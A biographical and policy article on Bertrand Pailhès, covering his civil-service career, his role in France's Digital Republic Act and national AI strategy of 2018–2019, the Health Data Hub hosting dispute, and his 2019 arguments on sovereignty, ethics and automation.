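# Bertrand Pailhès: coordinator of France's AI strategy and technology director of the CNIL

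## Training and first posts, up to 2018

Bertrand Pailhès is a French engineer and civil servant. He coordinated France's artificial intelligence strategy in 2018 and 2019, then spent about five years as director of technology and innovation at the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), the country's independent data protection authority. Most of the dates of his career come from two speaker biographies, *Bertrand Pailhés* from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) and a shorter one from the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP) conference.

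- Before 2013: ARCEP, the telecommunications regulator, and the CNIL's technology expertise department.
- 2013: the staff of Fleur Pellerin, minister for the digital economy.
- 2015: chief of staff to Axelle Lemaire, secretary of state for digital affairs.
- July 2018 to November 2019: national coordinator of the AI strategy.
- November 2019 to 2024: director of technology and innovation at the CNIL. CNIL (2024) announced Michel Combot as his successor from 1 October 2024.
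- Since then: the Institut national de l'information géographique et forestière (IGN), which maps France and surveys its forests. IGN (2025) gives his title as director of data, maps, forest and territories.

### An engineer's route into the state

Pailhès graduated from Télécom ParisTech, an engineering school for telecommunications and computing, and from Sciences Po Paris, which teaches politics, law and economics. The French version of the IAPP biography also calls him "ingénieur des Mines". This could mean a degree from one of the Mines engineering schools or membership of the Corps des mines, which is much rarer.

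In the French civil service, a corps is a body of officials who share the same rules on recruitment, grades and promotion, and who remain members when they change posts. The Corps des mines is the most prestigious of several engineering corps, and its work has long extended beyond mining. Mines Paris' *Le Corps des mines* (2024) counts 1,200 members, 700 of them working in the administration, and lists digital technology among their fields. Only 18 people join each year: ten from the École polytechnique, two from the écoles normales supérieures, two from the Mines and Télécom schools, and four with professional experience. *Corps des Mines* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article, notes that members are called "ingénieurs des Mines" and often alternate between government and large companies.

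Pailhès probably belongs to the Corps des mines, though the evidence does not prove it. Graduates of the Mines schools who do not enter the corps have traditionally used another title, "ingénieur civil des mines". An order published by the corps allows its trainee engineers to come from Télécom, where he studied. The January 2009 decree on the corps' status also lets members serve in independent authorities, with the agreement of the authority concerned, which would fit his early jobs. Télécom Paris' *Mounir Mahjoubi nomme Bertrand Pailhès (diplômé Télécom et Mines) pour coordonner la* (2018) presents him as a graduate of both schools, which could describe either a corps member or an ordinary graduate. By contrast, IGN's *Sébastien SORIANO* (2020), the curriculum vitae of ARCEP's president from 2015, makes Soriano's membership clear by placing "corps des mines" next to "ingénieur".

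The better-known route to the top of the French administration was the École nationale d'administration (ENA), which the Institut national du service public replaced in 2022. ENA selected students by competitive examination, trained them as generalists, and ranked them at the end; the highest-ranked chose first among bodies such as the Conseil d'État and the Inspection des finances. State engineers are selected on mathematics and science in their early twenties or before, and learn administration afterwards. The two groups have equal legal status, which Bovis, in *L'Etat a-t-il encore besoin de grands corps d'ingénieurs dans la Haute Fonction*, traces to a 1958 ordinance under which the president appoints the members of both by decree. In 2025 the Ministère de la Fonction publique drafted a reform to align the engineers' rules with those of the new corps of state administrators. Sciences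 Po was the usual preparation for ENA, so Pailhès had some of the generalists' schooling too.

### Two regulators and two cabinets

His first two employers were independent authorities, public bodies that take decisions without instructions from a minister. ARCEP regulates telephone and internet operators. According to Soriano's curriculum vitae, its work includes 4G and fibre coverage, "net neutrality" (the rule that operators treat all internet traffic alike) and, only since 2019, newspaper distribution.

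The CNIL, created in 1978, advises the government, handles complaints from the public, inspects organisations that hold personal data, and can fine them. ActuIA's *CNIL* describes its present task as enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in France. This European Union law, which has applied since May 2018, sets the conditions for collecting and using information about identifiable people, gives those people rights to see and correct it, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Denis (2024), then the CNIL's president, calls it a worldwide standard in *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination en qualité*. The CNIL was weaker when Pailhès first joined it. It applied a French act of 1978 and could fine a company at most 150,000 euros for a first breach.

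He worked there in the technology expertise department, whose engineers help the lawyers and inspectors understand the systems they examine. The department is now part of the directorate for technologies, innovation and AI (CNIL, 2025). He returned in 2019 to lead an earlier form of that directorate. Neither biography gives his job title, dates or cases at either regulator, so his part in their decisions is unknown.

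In 2013 he moved into politics, joining the ministerial cabinet of Pellerin, a junior minister. In France, a cabinet is a minister's personal staff. The minister chooses its members, who negotiate with other ministries, pass instructions to the permanent directorates, and lose their posts when the minister leaves. In reply to a written question from the deputy Nicolas Dhuicq, Pellerin's ministry listed ten people: a chief of staff and deputy, a "chef de cabinet", one adviser for Parliament, one for the press, and five others. By February 2014 there were twelve, according to a reply to another deputy, Michel Zumkeller. Mounir Mahjoubi, who took over the digital portfolio in May 2017, told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that he had five. In offices of this size one adviser can be responsible for a whole subject, but neither biography identifies the one Pailhès handled for Pellerin.

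Open Government Partnership's *Axelle Lemaire* records that Lemaire took over digital affairs on 9 April 2014. She made Pailhès her chief of staff in 2015, but what he did between those dates is unclear. Ministers appoint their cabinets by orders in the Journal officiel, the state's gazette, but the biographies cite no order and give only the year. He was in post by that autumn. The chief of staff, or "directeur de cabinet", runs the team, settles disagreements among the advisers, and represents the minister when ministries negotiate a text. The "chef de cabinet", despite the name, is a more junior aide who manages the diary and travel. The most important text for Lemaire's office was the bill for a Digital Republic.

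### What the Digital Republic Act changed for algorithms

The three parts of the Act of 7 October 2016 follow the republican motto. Liberty covers open data and open science, equality covers fair competition and the protection of users, and fraternity covers broadband and access for disabled people. The provisions on algorithms are mostly in the first part, among rules on administrative documents. They extend an older French right that lets any person ask a public body for a copy of the documents it holds.

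Article 2 added source code, the form in which programmers write software, to the list of such documents. Article 6 requires public bodies above a certain size to publish online, without waiting for a request, their main databases, the documents they have already released to somebody, and the rules of the main algorithms on which they base decisions about individuals. There are exceptions for security and other secrets protected by law. Public bodies must also share information with one another. The government's draft, in Arcep's *Projet de loi pour une République numérique*, opened with a duty on each administration to hand over documents that another needs for its public service. The final text, in Arcep's *Loi no 2016-1321 du 7 octobre 2016 pour une République numérique* (2016), also barred state bodies from charging each other for public information, starting in January 2017.

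Article 4 requires an administration that bases an individual decision on an algorithm to say so in the decision and, if the person concerned asks, to explain the rules of the processing and the main features of how it applied them. Under a decree of March 2017, the explanation must cover how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and their weights as applied to that person, and the operations the program carried out.

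Suppose a family benefits office writes to a couple with three children that their housing benefit will fall from 290 to 210 euros a month, and that a program calculated the new figure. The letter must mention the program and tell the couple that they can ask how it works. If they ask, the office must explain, in terms they can follow, which income, rent and number of children the program used and which scale it applied. The couple see that it counted two children instead of three. They can correct the record and, if the office refuses to recalculate, appeal citing that error. A neighbour or journalist with no claim of their own could separately ask for the source code, which would help find a fault affecting every family but would be of little use to this couple.

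The right to an explanation does not oblige the office to have a person decide the case again. It also applies only to decisions about individuals. If a program merely picks which families an inspector will visit, the office can argue that it has not yet decided anything, and the exceptions protect methods for detecting offences. The 2016 text set no consequence for omitting the notice from a decision. In June 2018, Parliament made decisions taken entirely by a program void without the notice, with effect from July 2020.

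Article 59 gave the CNIL the task of leading reflection on the ethical and social questions raised by digital technology. The CNIL, which until then had mostly applied rules, now also had a mandate to discuss what the rules should be. It used this mandate at once, holding a public debate on algorithms and AI during 2017 and publishing a report that December. The Act also raised the CNIL's maximum fine to three million euros, a temporary limit until the GDPR applied.

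### His part in the law

*Les outils numériques gouvernementaux au service de la loi* (Laurent, Badouard and colleagues, 2018) quotes at length an interview of 9 June 2017 in which Pailhès described the drafting of the bill. Normally, he explained, a government department has a need and produces a draft, the minister's cabinet decides between options, and long negotiations with other ministries follow. Lemaire's office could not do this because the department it relied on, the Direction générale des entreprises, had no competence over some of the bill's subjects. The cabinet therefore had to find either other departments or "other means" of getting the articles written.

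One of those means was a public consultation. On 26 September 2015 the prime minister, Manuel Valls, and Lemaire put the draft bill online for three weeks, and anyone could propose changes, argue for or against an article, add a source or vote. Laurent and colleagues count 31,000 active participants, 8,500 contributions and 147,000 votes, while the Open Government Partnership counts just over 20,000 participants. The government added five articles and made 90 changes as a result. The bill reached Parliament in January 2016 and passed on 28 September.

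The organisers had disagreed about the votes. Pailhès recalled an initial objection that making law could not be a matter of "likes", and said the cabinet hesitated before agreeing to them. Cap Collectif, the company that built the site, had predicted that people who agreed would vote and people who disagreed would write. He thought the results supported this, since all but four or five articles drew more than 80% favourable votes. He said the result later "served us a lot" in giving the bill legitimacy, because the cabinet could cite average support of 89%.

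That figure deserves some caution. As Laurent and colleagues point out, participants voted on whether an article would achieve the government's stated aims for it, not on whether they wanted it, so a person could vote yes while disliking the aims. Opinion was also much more evenly split among the participants who wrote arguments. Yann Bonnet, secretary general of the Conseil national du numérique, the advisory council that had run an earlier consultation, had little faith in the votes because a lobby could sway them by emailing enough people. Georges-Étienne Faure, an adviser to Valls, regretted that civil servants stayed out of the discussion, which left citizens talking mostly to each other. Digital rights groups, including La Quadrature du Net, found more progress in the form of the exercise than in its substance.

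CPDP credits Pailhès with having "led the adoption" of the Act, while the IAPP biography describes him as working on it as chief of staff. The second wording is safer because Lemaire answered for the bill in public and in Parliament, and Parliament adopted it after the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on its bills, had prompted many changes. In *Fabriquer la loi pour une République numérique* (2019), Lemaire presents the making of the law as an attempt to join political thought to action through design. Still, "led" has some basis, since Pailhès ran the minister's office and helped to choose the unusual procedure. The interview supports a large role in how the government prepared the bill, but it does not show who wrote the articles on algorithms, so they should not be credited to him personally. The law may soon change. #Leplusimportant's *Nouvelle PPL pour repenser la loi sur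 la République Numérique (2016)* (2026) reports a meeting of 9 June 2026 at which public and private organisations began work on a bill to update it.

Lemaire resigned in February 2017 to work on the Socialist presidential campaign, according to Surf Wiki, and her cabinet left office with her. Neither biography lists a post for Pailhès for more than a year afterward, and the interview that June identifies him only by his old job. His next known position is national coordinator for AI, which he took up in July 2018.

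## Coordinating the national AI strategy, 2018 to 2019

The job Pailhès took in the summer of 2018 was new. In September 2017 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, had given Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, six months to work out a national policy on AI. The mission ended on 8 March 2018, and its report, Villani (2018), recommended a "haut délégué à l'IA", a senior official to coordinate the government's work. Villani thought the planned changes were too large to manage without one, and pointed to the Office for AI that the British government had just announced.

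Villani proposed that the official answer to the minister for digital affairs, run a network of contacts in the other ministries, and link the state with private companies. The official would get technical help from DINSIC, the directorate under the prime minister that coordinates the state's computer systems. Villani also wanted about thirty AI specialists at DINSIC to advise administrations and build prototypes.

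President Emmanuel Macron announced the strategy on 29 March 2018. According to Etalab's *2ème Comité interministériel de la transformation publique* (2018), it had four parts: support for the AI sector, open data, specific projects, and a debate on ethics. A call for AI projects inside the administration opened on 14 June, before there was a coordinator, and drew 52 applications.

Sources disagree about when Pailhès started. IAPP gives July 2018, but Télécom Paris reported on 25 September that the digital minister, Mahjoubi, had appointed him and attached him to DINSIC. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, dates the start of the first coordinator's term to February 2018. That is probably a mistake, because Villani had not yet finished his report and Macron had not yet announced the strategy. Pailhès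 said on 26 September 2019 that he had arrived "a little over a year" earlier. July fits that best, with his appointment reported after the summer.

### A coordinator without command

He made that remark at a hearing of OPECST, the French Parliament's joint office for assessing scientific and technological choices. The Assemblée nationale's transcript, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019), is the fullest account of how the job worked. Two deputies and four senators attended, including Villani, who asked most of the questions and was therefore checking how his own plan was being carried out.

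The government's work on AI covered five fields: research, the economy, health, the armed forces and public administration. In each field, a ministry had a team of five to ten people to carry out the measures. Pailhès kept these teams in touch with one another, checked that they did what the president had announced, and helped where a subject needed longer preparation. He also took on what he called "orphan" subjects, those that belonged to no ministry, of which ethics was the main one.

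He tracked all this in an Excel table of some sixty colour-coded rows, which he updated regularly. He did not want to build a huge bureaucracy to produce reports. He accepted that some administrations started AI projects without telling him. He did not follow the customs service's use of data, for example. When Villani asked him a long series of questions, he warned that ministries had not always given him their latest news.

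Pailhès described no power to give ministries orders or move their money. According to Villani's report, DINSIC could veto ministries' computer projects above nine million euros, but Pailhès mentioned no such veto for the AI strategy. He helped each ministry launch its part, left it some autonomy, and checked that no two ministries were working against each other. When the deputy Claude de Ganay asked whether he helped choose the researchers who received funding, he replied that he played a very minor part, since he had scientific training but no doctorate in AI. Inria, the national research institute for computer science, coordinated that programme.

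Pailhès could keep the ministries' choices in line with the four sectors that Villani had prioritised: health, the environment, transport, and defence and security. The government asked the new research institutes to address all four, but none of the winning institutes chose defence. As coordinator, Pailhès could not fill that gap himself, so the armed forces ministry supported extra research posts elsewhere, including at the university cluster at Saclay, south of Paris.

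He said one of his first aims was to make the policy robust enough that ministries would carry it out even if fashions, cabinets or political priorities changed.

The coordinator led a steering committee that included nine ministries, Inria and the secretariat for public investment. The Cour des comptes, France's audit court, later counted more than twenty bodies directly involved in the first phase of the strategy, from 2018 to 2022, and found that their functions were not always clearly defined.

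### The budget

Pailhès put the budget at 1.5 billion euros of public money over 2018 to 2022, and described it as the additional effort tied to the strategy. But the Cour des comptes found that the government mostly redirected existing ministry budgets and investment funds, which let it announce measures quickly without creating new schemes. Much of the money was therefore not new spending, though it may have been new to AI.

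The table sets the split he gave at the hearing beside the court's later reconstruction, in millions of euros.

| Area | Pailhès, September 2019 | Cour des comptes: planned | Cour des comptes: committed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | about 700 | 445 | 588 |
| Higher education below doctorate | not given separately | 128 | 0 |
| Defence and security | about 400 | 410 | 366 |
| Economy | about 290 | 390 | 114 |
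| Public services, including health data | about 10% of the total | 154 | 204 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The two versions of the plan have nearly the same total, but one gives research at least 100 million euros more, and the economy at least 100 million euros less, than the other. Officials probably put some programmes under different headings in each version. DINSIC's *Intelligence artificielle*, a set of slides on the strategy and what it means for companies, supports this reading, because in it Pailhès grouped research with training and gave them 44% together.

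He treated the defence figure as a minimum. It covered only investment and would build up gradually, under a military planning law that provided for 100 million euros a year. Public services had already exceeded their original one-tenth share, because administrations were starting more AI projects than the government had planned.

The budget comes to about 300 million euros a year over five years. Pailhès compared this with the European Commission's goal of 20 billion a year for Europe to be competitive. The European figure covers every member state and includes private investment, while the French one is only public money. A fair comparison would include spending by French companies, but he said he could not give that figure. The audit court could not establish a reliable figure for private funding in 2025 either. The Chinese government's investment was a closer comparison. Citing the newspaper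 La Tribune, he put it at 13.5 billion dollars over three years, which is more than ten times the French rate.

### What stood after eighteen months

By September 2019, research was well ahead of the other parts of the strategy, and Pailhès reported that every action in that field had started. The centrepiece was a group of four institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, known as 3IA, for "instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle". Most of their money would go to chairs, each of which funds a named researcher to pursue a set programme. An international jury of about a dozen AI researchers judged the institutes' projects and the proposed chairs. The winning institutes then revised some of their chairs, and the final list resulted from discussions between the jury, the institutes, Inria, the national research funding agency and the research ministry.

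Pailhès expected 120 to 130 chairs in the four institutes, about forty of them in Paris, and around forty more elsewhere after a separate call. The Cour des comptes later counted slightly more, with 150 in the institutes and 43 outside them. In September 2019 the institutes still existed mainly as decisions and lists of names. They signed their funding agreements in the summer of 2020 and, according to the court, began operating only in 2021.

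He acknowledged that the chairs would strengthen French research but were not large enough to attract the stars. Each was worth between 250,000 and one million euros, less than a major European research grant, while the biggest names in the United States or Canada could expect 5 to 20 million. He used this as an example of how a goal can change when officials turn it into a call for projects. The court's figures support his point, since only 8% of the institutes' chairs were international.

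Villani asked about Saclay, one of the best-known French centres for AI, which had failed to win an institute. Pailhès replied that Saclay already had a different publicly funded AI institute and would belong to the wider national network. He knew of no plan for a second round. The audit court later criticised the selection for giving more weight to the merits of each project than to the strength of the institution behind it, and cited Saclay's exclusion as a consequence.

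Researchers were also about to get a new public supercomputer, Jean Zay, which had just finished its tests and would be free for open research. When it entered service, it could perform 16 million billion operations a second, compared with 200 million billion for Summit in the United States. Machines in Switzerland and Italy were also faster. The state more than doubled Jean Zay's capacity by June 2022, but demand exceeded supply after every extension. The Cour des comptes counts the supercomputer among the clear successes of the strategy's first phase.

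Another goal was to double the number of new AI doctorates from 250 to 500 a year. The court counted about 300 doctoral contracts and a hundred theses carried out with companies, as well as nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers whom the institutes had funded over four years. These totals cover several years and partly different groups, so they cannot be compared with a yearly target, and it is hard to tell whether France reached it.

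The most advanced measure for companies was the "Grands défis" (great challenges), a programme that funds risky innovation aimed at a social problem. The first two challenges, in 2018, were on medical diagnosis and on ways to certify that AI systems are reliable enough for their use. A third, on automated cybersecurity, followed in 2019. Pailhès said the budget was about 30 million euros.

DINSIC's *Intelligence artificielle* (2019) announced on 17 July that public administrations would test 15 more AI projects. The armed forces ministry published its own AI plan in September. By then, the Health Data Hub was weeks from its legal creation, and France and Canada had won support at the G7 summit in Biarritz for an international panel of AI experts.

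### What lagged, and Villani's criticism

Training was the weakest part of the strategy. Villani's report had called for tripling or quadrupling the number of AI students, but the government settled for doubling it. Pailhès could say that the number of master's programmes in AI had risen from about 18 in 2015 to 35 in 2018, but not how many students were in them. Because universities are autonomous, the state has difficulty counting their students and few ways to make universities open places. He did not think demand was the problem. He had heard that every final-year student at one Paris engineering school chose big data or AI, and that courses on energy or water were becoming difficult to fill.

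Training for people already in work was still at the diagnosis stage, apart from some detailed work in the northern region of Hauts-de-France. Pailhès thought that someone with a master's degree in physics, mechanics or chemistry could learn to apply machine learning in their own trade within six months to a year. He was monitoring Elements of AI, a Finnish course, but France had not yet set up an equivalent.

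He also said the government had "no major instrument" for spreading AI to ordinary companies. The economy ministry had published its part of the strategy only in July 2019. The environment was one of the four priority sectors, but the ministry responsible had not presented its data strategy. Officials were using AI to calculate how much land was being built over. Plans to use it more widely in environmental inspections, and to limit its energy consumption, were still to come.

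Closing the session, Villani said that everything was moving forward, but at uneven speeds. Monitoring covered money, actions and institutions well, but not people, so he wanted figures on staff and students. He also wanted a comparison with competitors, because France could carry out its plan perfectly and still fall behind if the United States and China moved faster.

Pailhès had no chance to reply, but he had already addressed parts of this. He had said that progress was uneven because each ministry worked separately, and that some subjects, such as training, depended on many bodies outside the state. Villani had asked him whether a recent law letting public researchers spend half their time at a private company had slowed departures to Google, Facebook and others. Pailhès had no estimate and promised to look for one, but he had the impression that fewer researchers were leaving than in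 March 2018.

He had said that he and Inria were still designing measures of France's position, and that he could not yet tell whether it ranked fifth or eighth in AI research. He preferred to rely on the monitoring that the European Commission and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, were setting up than to create a separate French system. This was sensible for rankings but helped less with student numbers, where he agreed that the work remained to be done and called it one of his priorities. Villani's complaint on that point was fair, and the budget later confirmed it, as the state committed none of the 128 million euros planned for higher education below the doctorate.

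### After Pailhès

Pailhès left for the CNIL in November 2019, about sixteen months after he started, and the post then seems to have stayed empty for four months. Premier ministre's *Nomination de M. Renaud Vedel comme Coordinateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2020) announced on 9 March that Vedel, a senior civil servant who had coordinated AI work at the interior ministry, would succeed him. The government moved the job from DINSIC, by then renamed DINUM, to the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise because it wanted more attention to industry and to companies' use of AI. Pailhès had reported little progress in these areas.

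The French government named Guillaume Avrin national AI coordinator on 26 January 2023 (French government, 2023). Avrin, an engineer with a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience, had led work on testing AI systems at the national measurement laboratory. He left in June 2025 for a start-up, according to ActuIA's *Guillaume Avrin steps down as National AI Coordinator and joins Arlequin AI*.

In November 2025, the Cour des comptes credited the strategy's first phase with building up research centres and computing power, and with keeping France visible in European AI research. It found less progress in defence, public services and the economy. The armed forces ministry had in practice run its part separately. About a third of Villani's recommendations had still largely not been carried out.

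The court criticized the management more harshly. Officials had great difficulty reconstructing what they had spent, and had gradually stopped maintaining the indicators used to follow the strategy. Pailhès bears little responsibility for this. He held the post for less than a third of the five-year phase, and his table was up to date in September 2019. But the complaint about indicators does concern one of his aims, which was to build a policy that the administration would keep following whoever was in charge.

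The court's first recommendation was to create a dedicated general secretariat by the end of 2025 to steer AI policy across ministries. Meanwhile, the coordinator's post was vacant again. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question of July 2026, the deputy Antoine Valentin says the vacancy lasted eight months, from July 2025 to March 2026, and asks the government which decisions the vacancy delayed. He attributes the finding to the court's report, but the report came out four months before the vacancy ended, so the attribution cannot be right.

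## What he argued about AI in 2019

Pailhès spoke in 2019 as an official presenting government policy. Much of what he defended came from Villani's report or Macron's speech, so it shows what he was willing to argue for, but only sometimes what he personally believed. The sources for his arguments are the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès* (2019), from the September hearing, and the slides for companies that DINSIC issued in or after July.

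### Value and sovereignty

He gave the strategy two main aims: to keep in France the economic value that AI creates, and to develop an ethical, European model of the technology. Protecting sovereignty and improving people's lives were important but less central. He argued that AI brings in new companies and reduces what established ones earn, so France had to make sure the gains did not all go abroad. He cited forecasts of a world market of 37 billion dollars in 2025 and a 40% rise in productivity by 2035, but admitted that many people might dispute such figures.

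France had world leaders in retail, energy, banking and insurance, but none in technology. "From my point of view", he said, these companies would greatly increase the value of AI by using it in their own work. The economy ministry's plan therefore favoured software, integration and components for industrial systems over general-purpose platforms or graphics chips. This followed Mission Villani's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), which argued that Europe's place in AI need not depend on a "Google européen". However, a French bank that runs its AI on an American company's servers still pays part of the gains to that company.

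Senator Stéphane Piednoir said that France had almost given up on a national "sovereign cloud", meaning computing services under French control. Pailhès thought France should not aim for a single national supplier, because the market was open and the state could not make companies choose it. He described a plan with three circles: full state control for the most critical data, a hybrid arrangement for the next level, and ordinary commercial services for the rest. Public investment in areas such as health and defence would help European suppliers grow.

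He illustrated the difficulty with OVH, a French hosting company one-twentieth the size of Amazon's cloud business. Both were growing by 30% a year, which keeps the ratio between them constant but widens the gap. If OVH's size is 1 and Amazon's is 20, the gap is 19. After five years, OVH is at 3.7 and Amazon at 74, so the gap is about 70. The gap matters because a new AI service costs about as much to develop for a small company as for a large one. To catch up within ten years, OVH would have to grow by about 75% a year while Amazon stayed at 30%.

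The example supports his case for concentrating public money where it matters most, but the state did not consistently do so. In July 2026 a parliamentary inquiry led by Philippe Latombe and Cyrielle Chatelain described France as "vassalisée", or made a vassal of the American technology companies, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. One witness told the Assemblée nationale that a ministerial adviser had called the government's record on digital sovereignty "schizophrenic". Later events gave more support to Pailhès's doubts about a single supplier. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded a 180-million-euro cloud contract to four companies, including OVH, according to the journalist Leo Marchandon.

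### Foreign laboratories in Paris

By 2019, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Samsung and Huawei had opened AI research centres in France, according to a parliamentary question file of the Assemblée nationale. Pailhès acknowledged that Google, Facebook and DeepMind had hired away many French researchers. He still preferred to have their laboratories in Paris, because the researchers might otherwise leave for California, New York or London. Those who stayed, he argued, might start a company, return to public research or teach within five years.

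Many academics worried that the foreign laboratories would hire away university researchers, because public salaries could not compete. A professor who leaves a public laboratory for Google in Paris is as lost to it as one who leaves for California, and may stop supervising doctoral students. Pailhès conceded that the announcements of early 2018 might have made the government look as if it were undermining the research it depended on. But he answered that the strategy relied mainly on public research, not on Google or DeepMind, and that the foreign laboratories would not grow forever.

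At least one later case fits his prediction closely. In 2023 Arthur Mensch, from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, from Facebook's parent company Meta, founded Mistral AI in Paris. It became France's best-known developer of language models. This shows that the route he described exists, but not whether it made up for the departures from public research.

### Rules as a source of trust

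Piednoir also asked how the state could persuade people to share their data when many French people had resisted even Linky, a smart electricity meter. Speaking "as an observer of digital policies for some years", Pailhès said Europe's approach was to build trust through regulation. He argued that market forces alone would feed suspicion, but that people who saw the state set rules and apply them would feel protected and share more readily. He thought the GDPR pushed in that direction, despite the questions it raised.

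He immediately conceded the privacy paradox, in which people say they worry about their data but give it away for a free service. If they share it without trusting anyone, distrust is not what limits data sharing. The paradox weakens his argument less when the state requests the data, because a public database offers no immediate service in return and people can oppose it politically, as they did with Linky.

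At the end of the hearing, Villani described the view of Kai-Fu Lee, a well-known AI specialist, that the United States and China would win the AI race at first, and China alone later, while regulation, slow coordination and scruples paralysed Europe. Villani did not endorse this view, but it was one reason he asked for a comparison of France with its competitors. Pailhès had already said that the European AI law, then only announced, would have to balance a European standard against the competitiveness of European companies. Neither man offered evidence on how much rules encourage sharing or slow companies down.

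### The Health Data Hub

Pailhès illustrated his argument with the Health Data Hub, which gives researchers and companies controlled access to health data, above all the records of what the national health insurance reimburses. He particularly liked a pilot project by Vidal, a company that supplies drug information to doctors. Vidal wanted to search those records for drug combinations that had actually harmed patients, so that its warnings would match the risk.

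He told the hearing that the platform would have its own rules and "hosting under public control", so that the state would control all of the infrastructure and access. He did not name the host. The government chose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, without a competitive tender. A study from November 2019, which Health Data Hub (2024) put online, dates the choice to February 2019, seven months before he spoke. The study also mentions workshops with DINSIC, where Pailhès worked, though this does not prove that he took part.

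He may have meant that a public body would decide who could use the data, which was true. But Microsoft ran the infrastructure, and American law can require American companies to hand over data they store in Europe. His description was wrong on that point, unless he meant a later platform rather than the prototype then under construction.

The dispute began within a year. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the platform, but it recognised that American intelligence services might request the data and called for further guarantees, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth in *French Highest Court Rejects Temporary Suspension of France's Health Data Hub* (2020). The health minister, Olivier Véran, promised a new solution within 18 months, according to a deputy's later question to the Assemblée nationale. Two cloud companies went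 to court when the ministry did not deliver it, and the Conseil d'État (2025) rejected their case.

Because of the American laws, the CNIL refused to let the platform hold a permanent copy of the full national dataset, but it did accept some uses. Its *Délibération n° 2023-146 du 21 décembre 2023* (2024) authorised a health data warehouse called EMC2 on the Microsoft-hosted platform. Pailhès was by then the CNIL's technology director, but its commissioners take such decisions.

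France's May 2024 law on digital security, known as SREN, requires operators handling sensitive data to use cloud providers that protect the data from access under non-European law, according to ActuIA's *AI and Health Data*. The government had six months to issue a decree setting out how to apply the law. *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026) notes that the decree was more than a year late by February 2026.

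Several associations challenged a CNIL authorisation of February 2025 that let the European Medicines Agency study French health data on the platform. In *Association Les Licornes célestes et autres* (2026), the Conseil d'État held that they could not rely on the 2024 law because the decree did not yet exist. It accepted that American requests for the data could not be ruled out entirely, but found the safeguards sufficient, including data centres in France, the replacement of names with codes, regular audits and a three-year limit.

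On 23 April 2026 the Plateforme des données de santé (2026), as the Hub is now called, chose the French company Scaleway to replace Microsoft. Its new director said in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Hela Ghariani* (2026) that eight providers had made offers and none met all of the roughly 350 requirements. She said French and European services had improved considerably since 2023, especially in managing identities and encryption keys. The platform expects to hold its own copy of the main database by early 2027. It will keep Azure running alongside for 12 to 18 months so that more than 250 research projects can continue.

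Microsoft's hosting cost about 10.5 million euros before tax between 2019 and February 2026, but the loss of trust may have done more harm. Ghariani's predecessor, Laurent Vilbœuf, told deputies in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Laurent Vilboeuf* (2026) that worry over the choice of Azure had quickly handicapped the platform. He said the dispute had damaged relations with its partners and was one reason researchers still waited too long for data, along with the pandemic and demanding regulation.

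Pailhès had said that people trust rules when someone applies them. Judges repeatedly found the Hub's arrangement lawful and many people still distrusted it, so legality alone was not enough. But the government had also broken a promise and left its own law without a decree, and by his argument, such failures make people suspicious. It also didn't help that officials were running pilot projects first and would base the platform's doctrine on them, which he said was because the matter was urgent.

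The case offers less evidence about ordinary patients, because reimbursement records enter the national database automatically and nobody had to decide whether to share them. The visible distrust came from associations, companies and institutions. The problem also extends beyond the Hub. In November 2026 the Cour des comptes regretted that the state had put 75 million euros into hospital data warehouses without fully securing their sovereignty, according to Boero (2026), in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux*.

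### Who should decide on ethics

Pailhès argued that AI scientists were central to ethical questions but could not prescribe the answers, because the people affected differed too much from one use to another. He had recently spent part of a Monday discussing with carmakers whether the public would accept autonomous vehicles, and that afternoon at a seminar on medical devices, which involved the same science but almost none of the same people.

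The government therefore planned an eighteen-month pilot within the Comité consultatif national d'éthique, France's advisory committee on bioethics. The pilot would start with autonomous vehicles, medical diagnosis and conversational agents, and help decide the form of a permanent body. Keeping scientists out of the lead creates a risk that people who do not understand a system will recommend safeguards it cannot provide.

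The pilot committee began in December 2019 with Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist at Inria, as its director and members from several other disciplines. It issued opinions on all three subjects between 2021 and 2023. In May 2024 the government replaced it with a permanent committee on digital ethics, whose advice is not binding. The plan Pailhès described was therefore carried out, but much more slowly than he expected.

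The international part of this work was the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which France and Canada had proposed. Pailhès called it an "IPCC" for AI, after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published research for governments. GPAI would provide independent expertise for public debate and decisions about AI. As a first step, 300 leading scientists were to meet in Paris in October 2019 to discuss the direction AI should take. Asking scientists to discuss this is slightly at odds with his view that they should not prescribe, unless they only supplied the evidence.

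Fifteen founding members launched GPAI in June 2020, with centres of expertise in Montreal and Paris and a secretariat at the OECD. Its experts mostly ran projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, and did not produce the regular, comprehensive reviews that give the IPCC its authority. In July 2024 the members merged GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI and kept the name. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025, is closer to the IPCC model.

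Pailhès also thought ethics would set Europe apart. But he acknowledged that China had just adopted ethical principles too, and said this should make Europeans ask themselves questions.

### Robots and jobs

One of his slides for companies carried the title "Automation does not always mean job losses". It compared two countries:

| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, 2014 | 32,000 | 176,000 |
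| Industrial jobs, 2019 (millions) | 3.2 | 8 |

Germany had 5.5 times as many robots as France and 2.5 times as many industrial jobs, or about 22 robots per thousand industrial jobs compared with 10 in France. The slide suggests that a country can automate heavily and keep its factories staffed.

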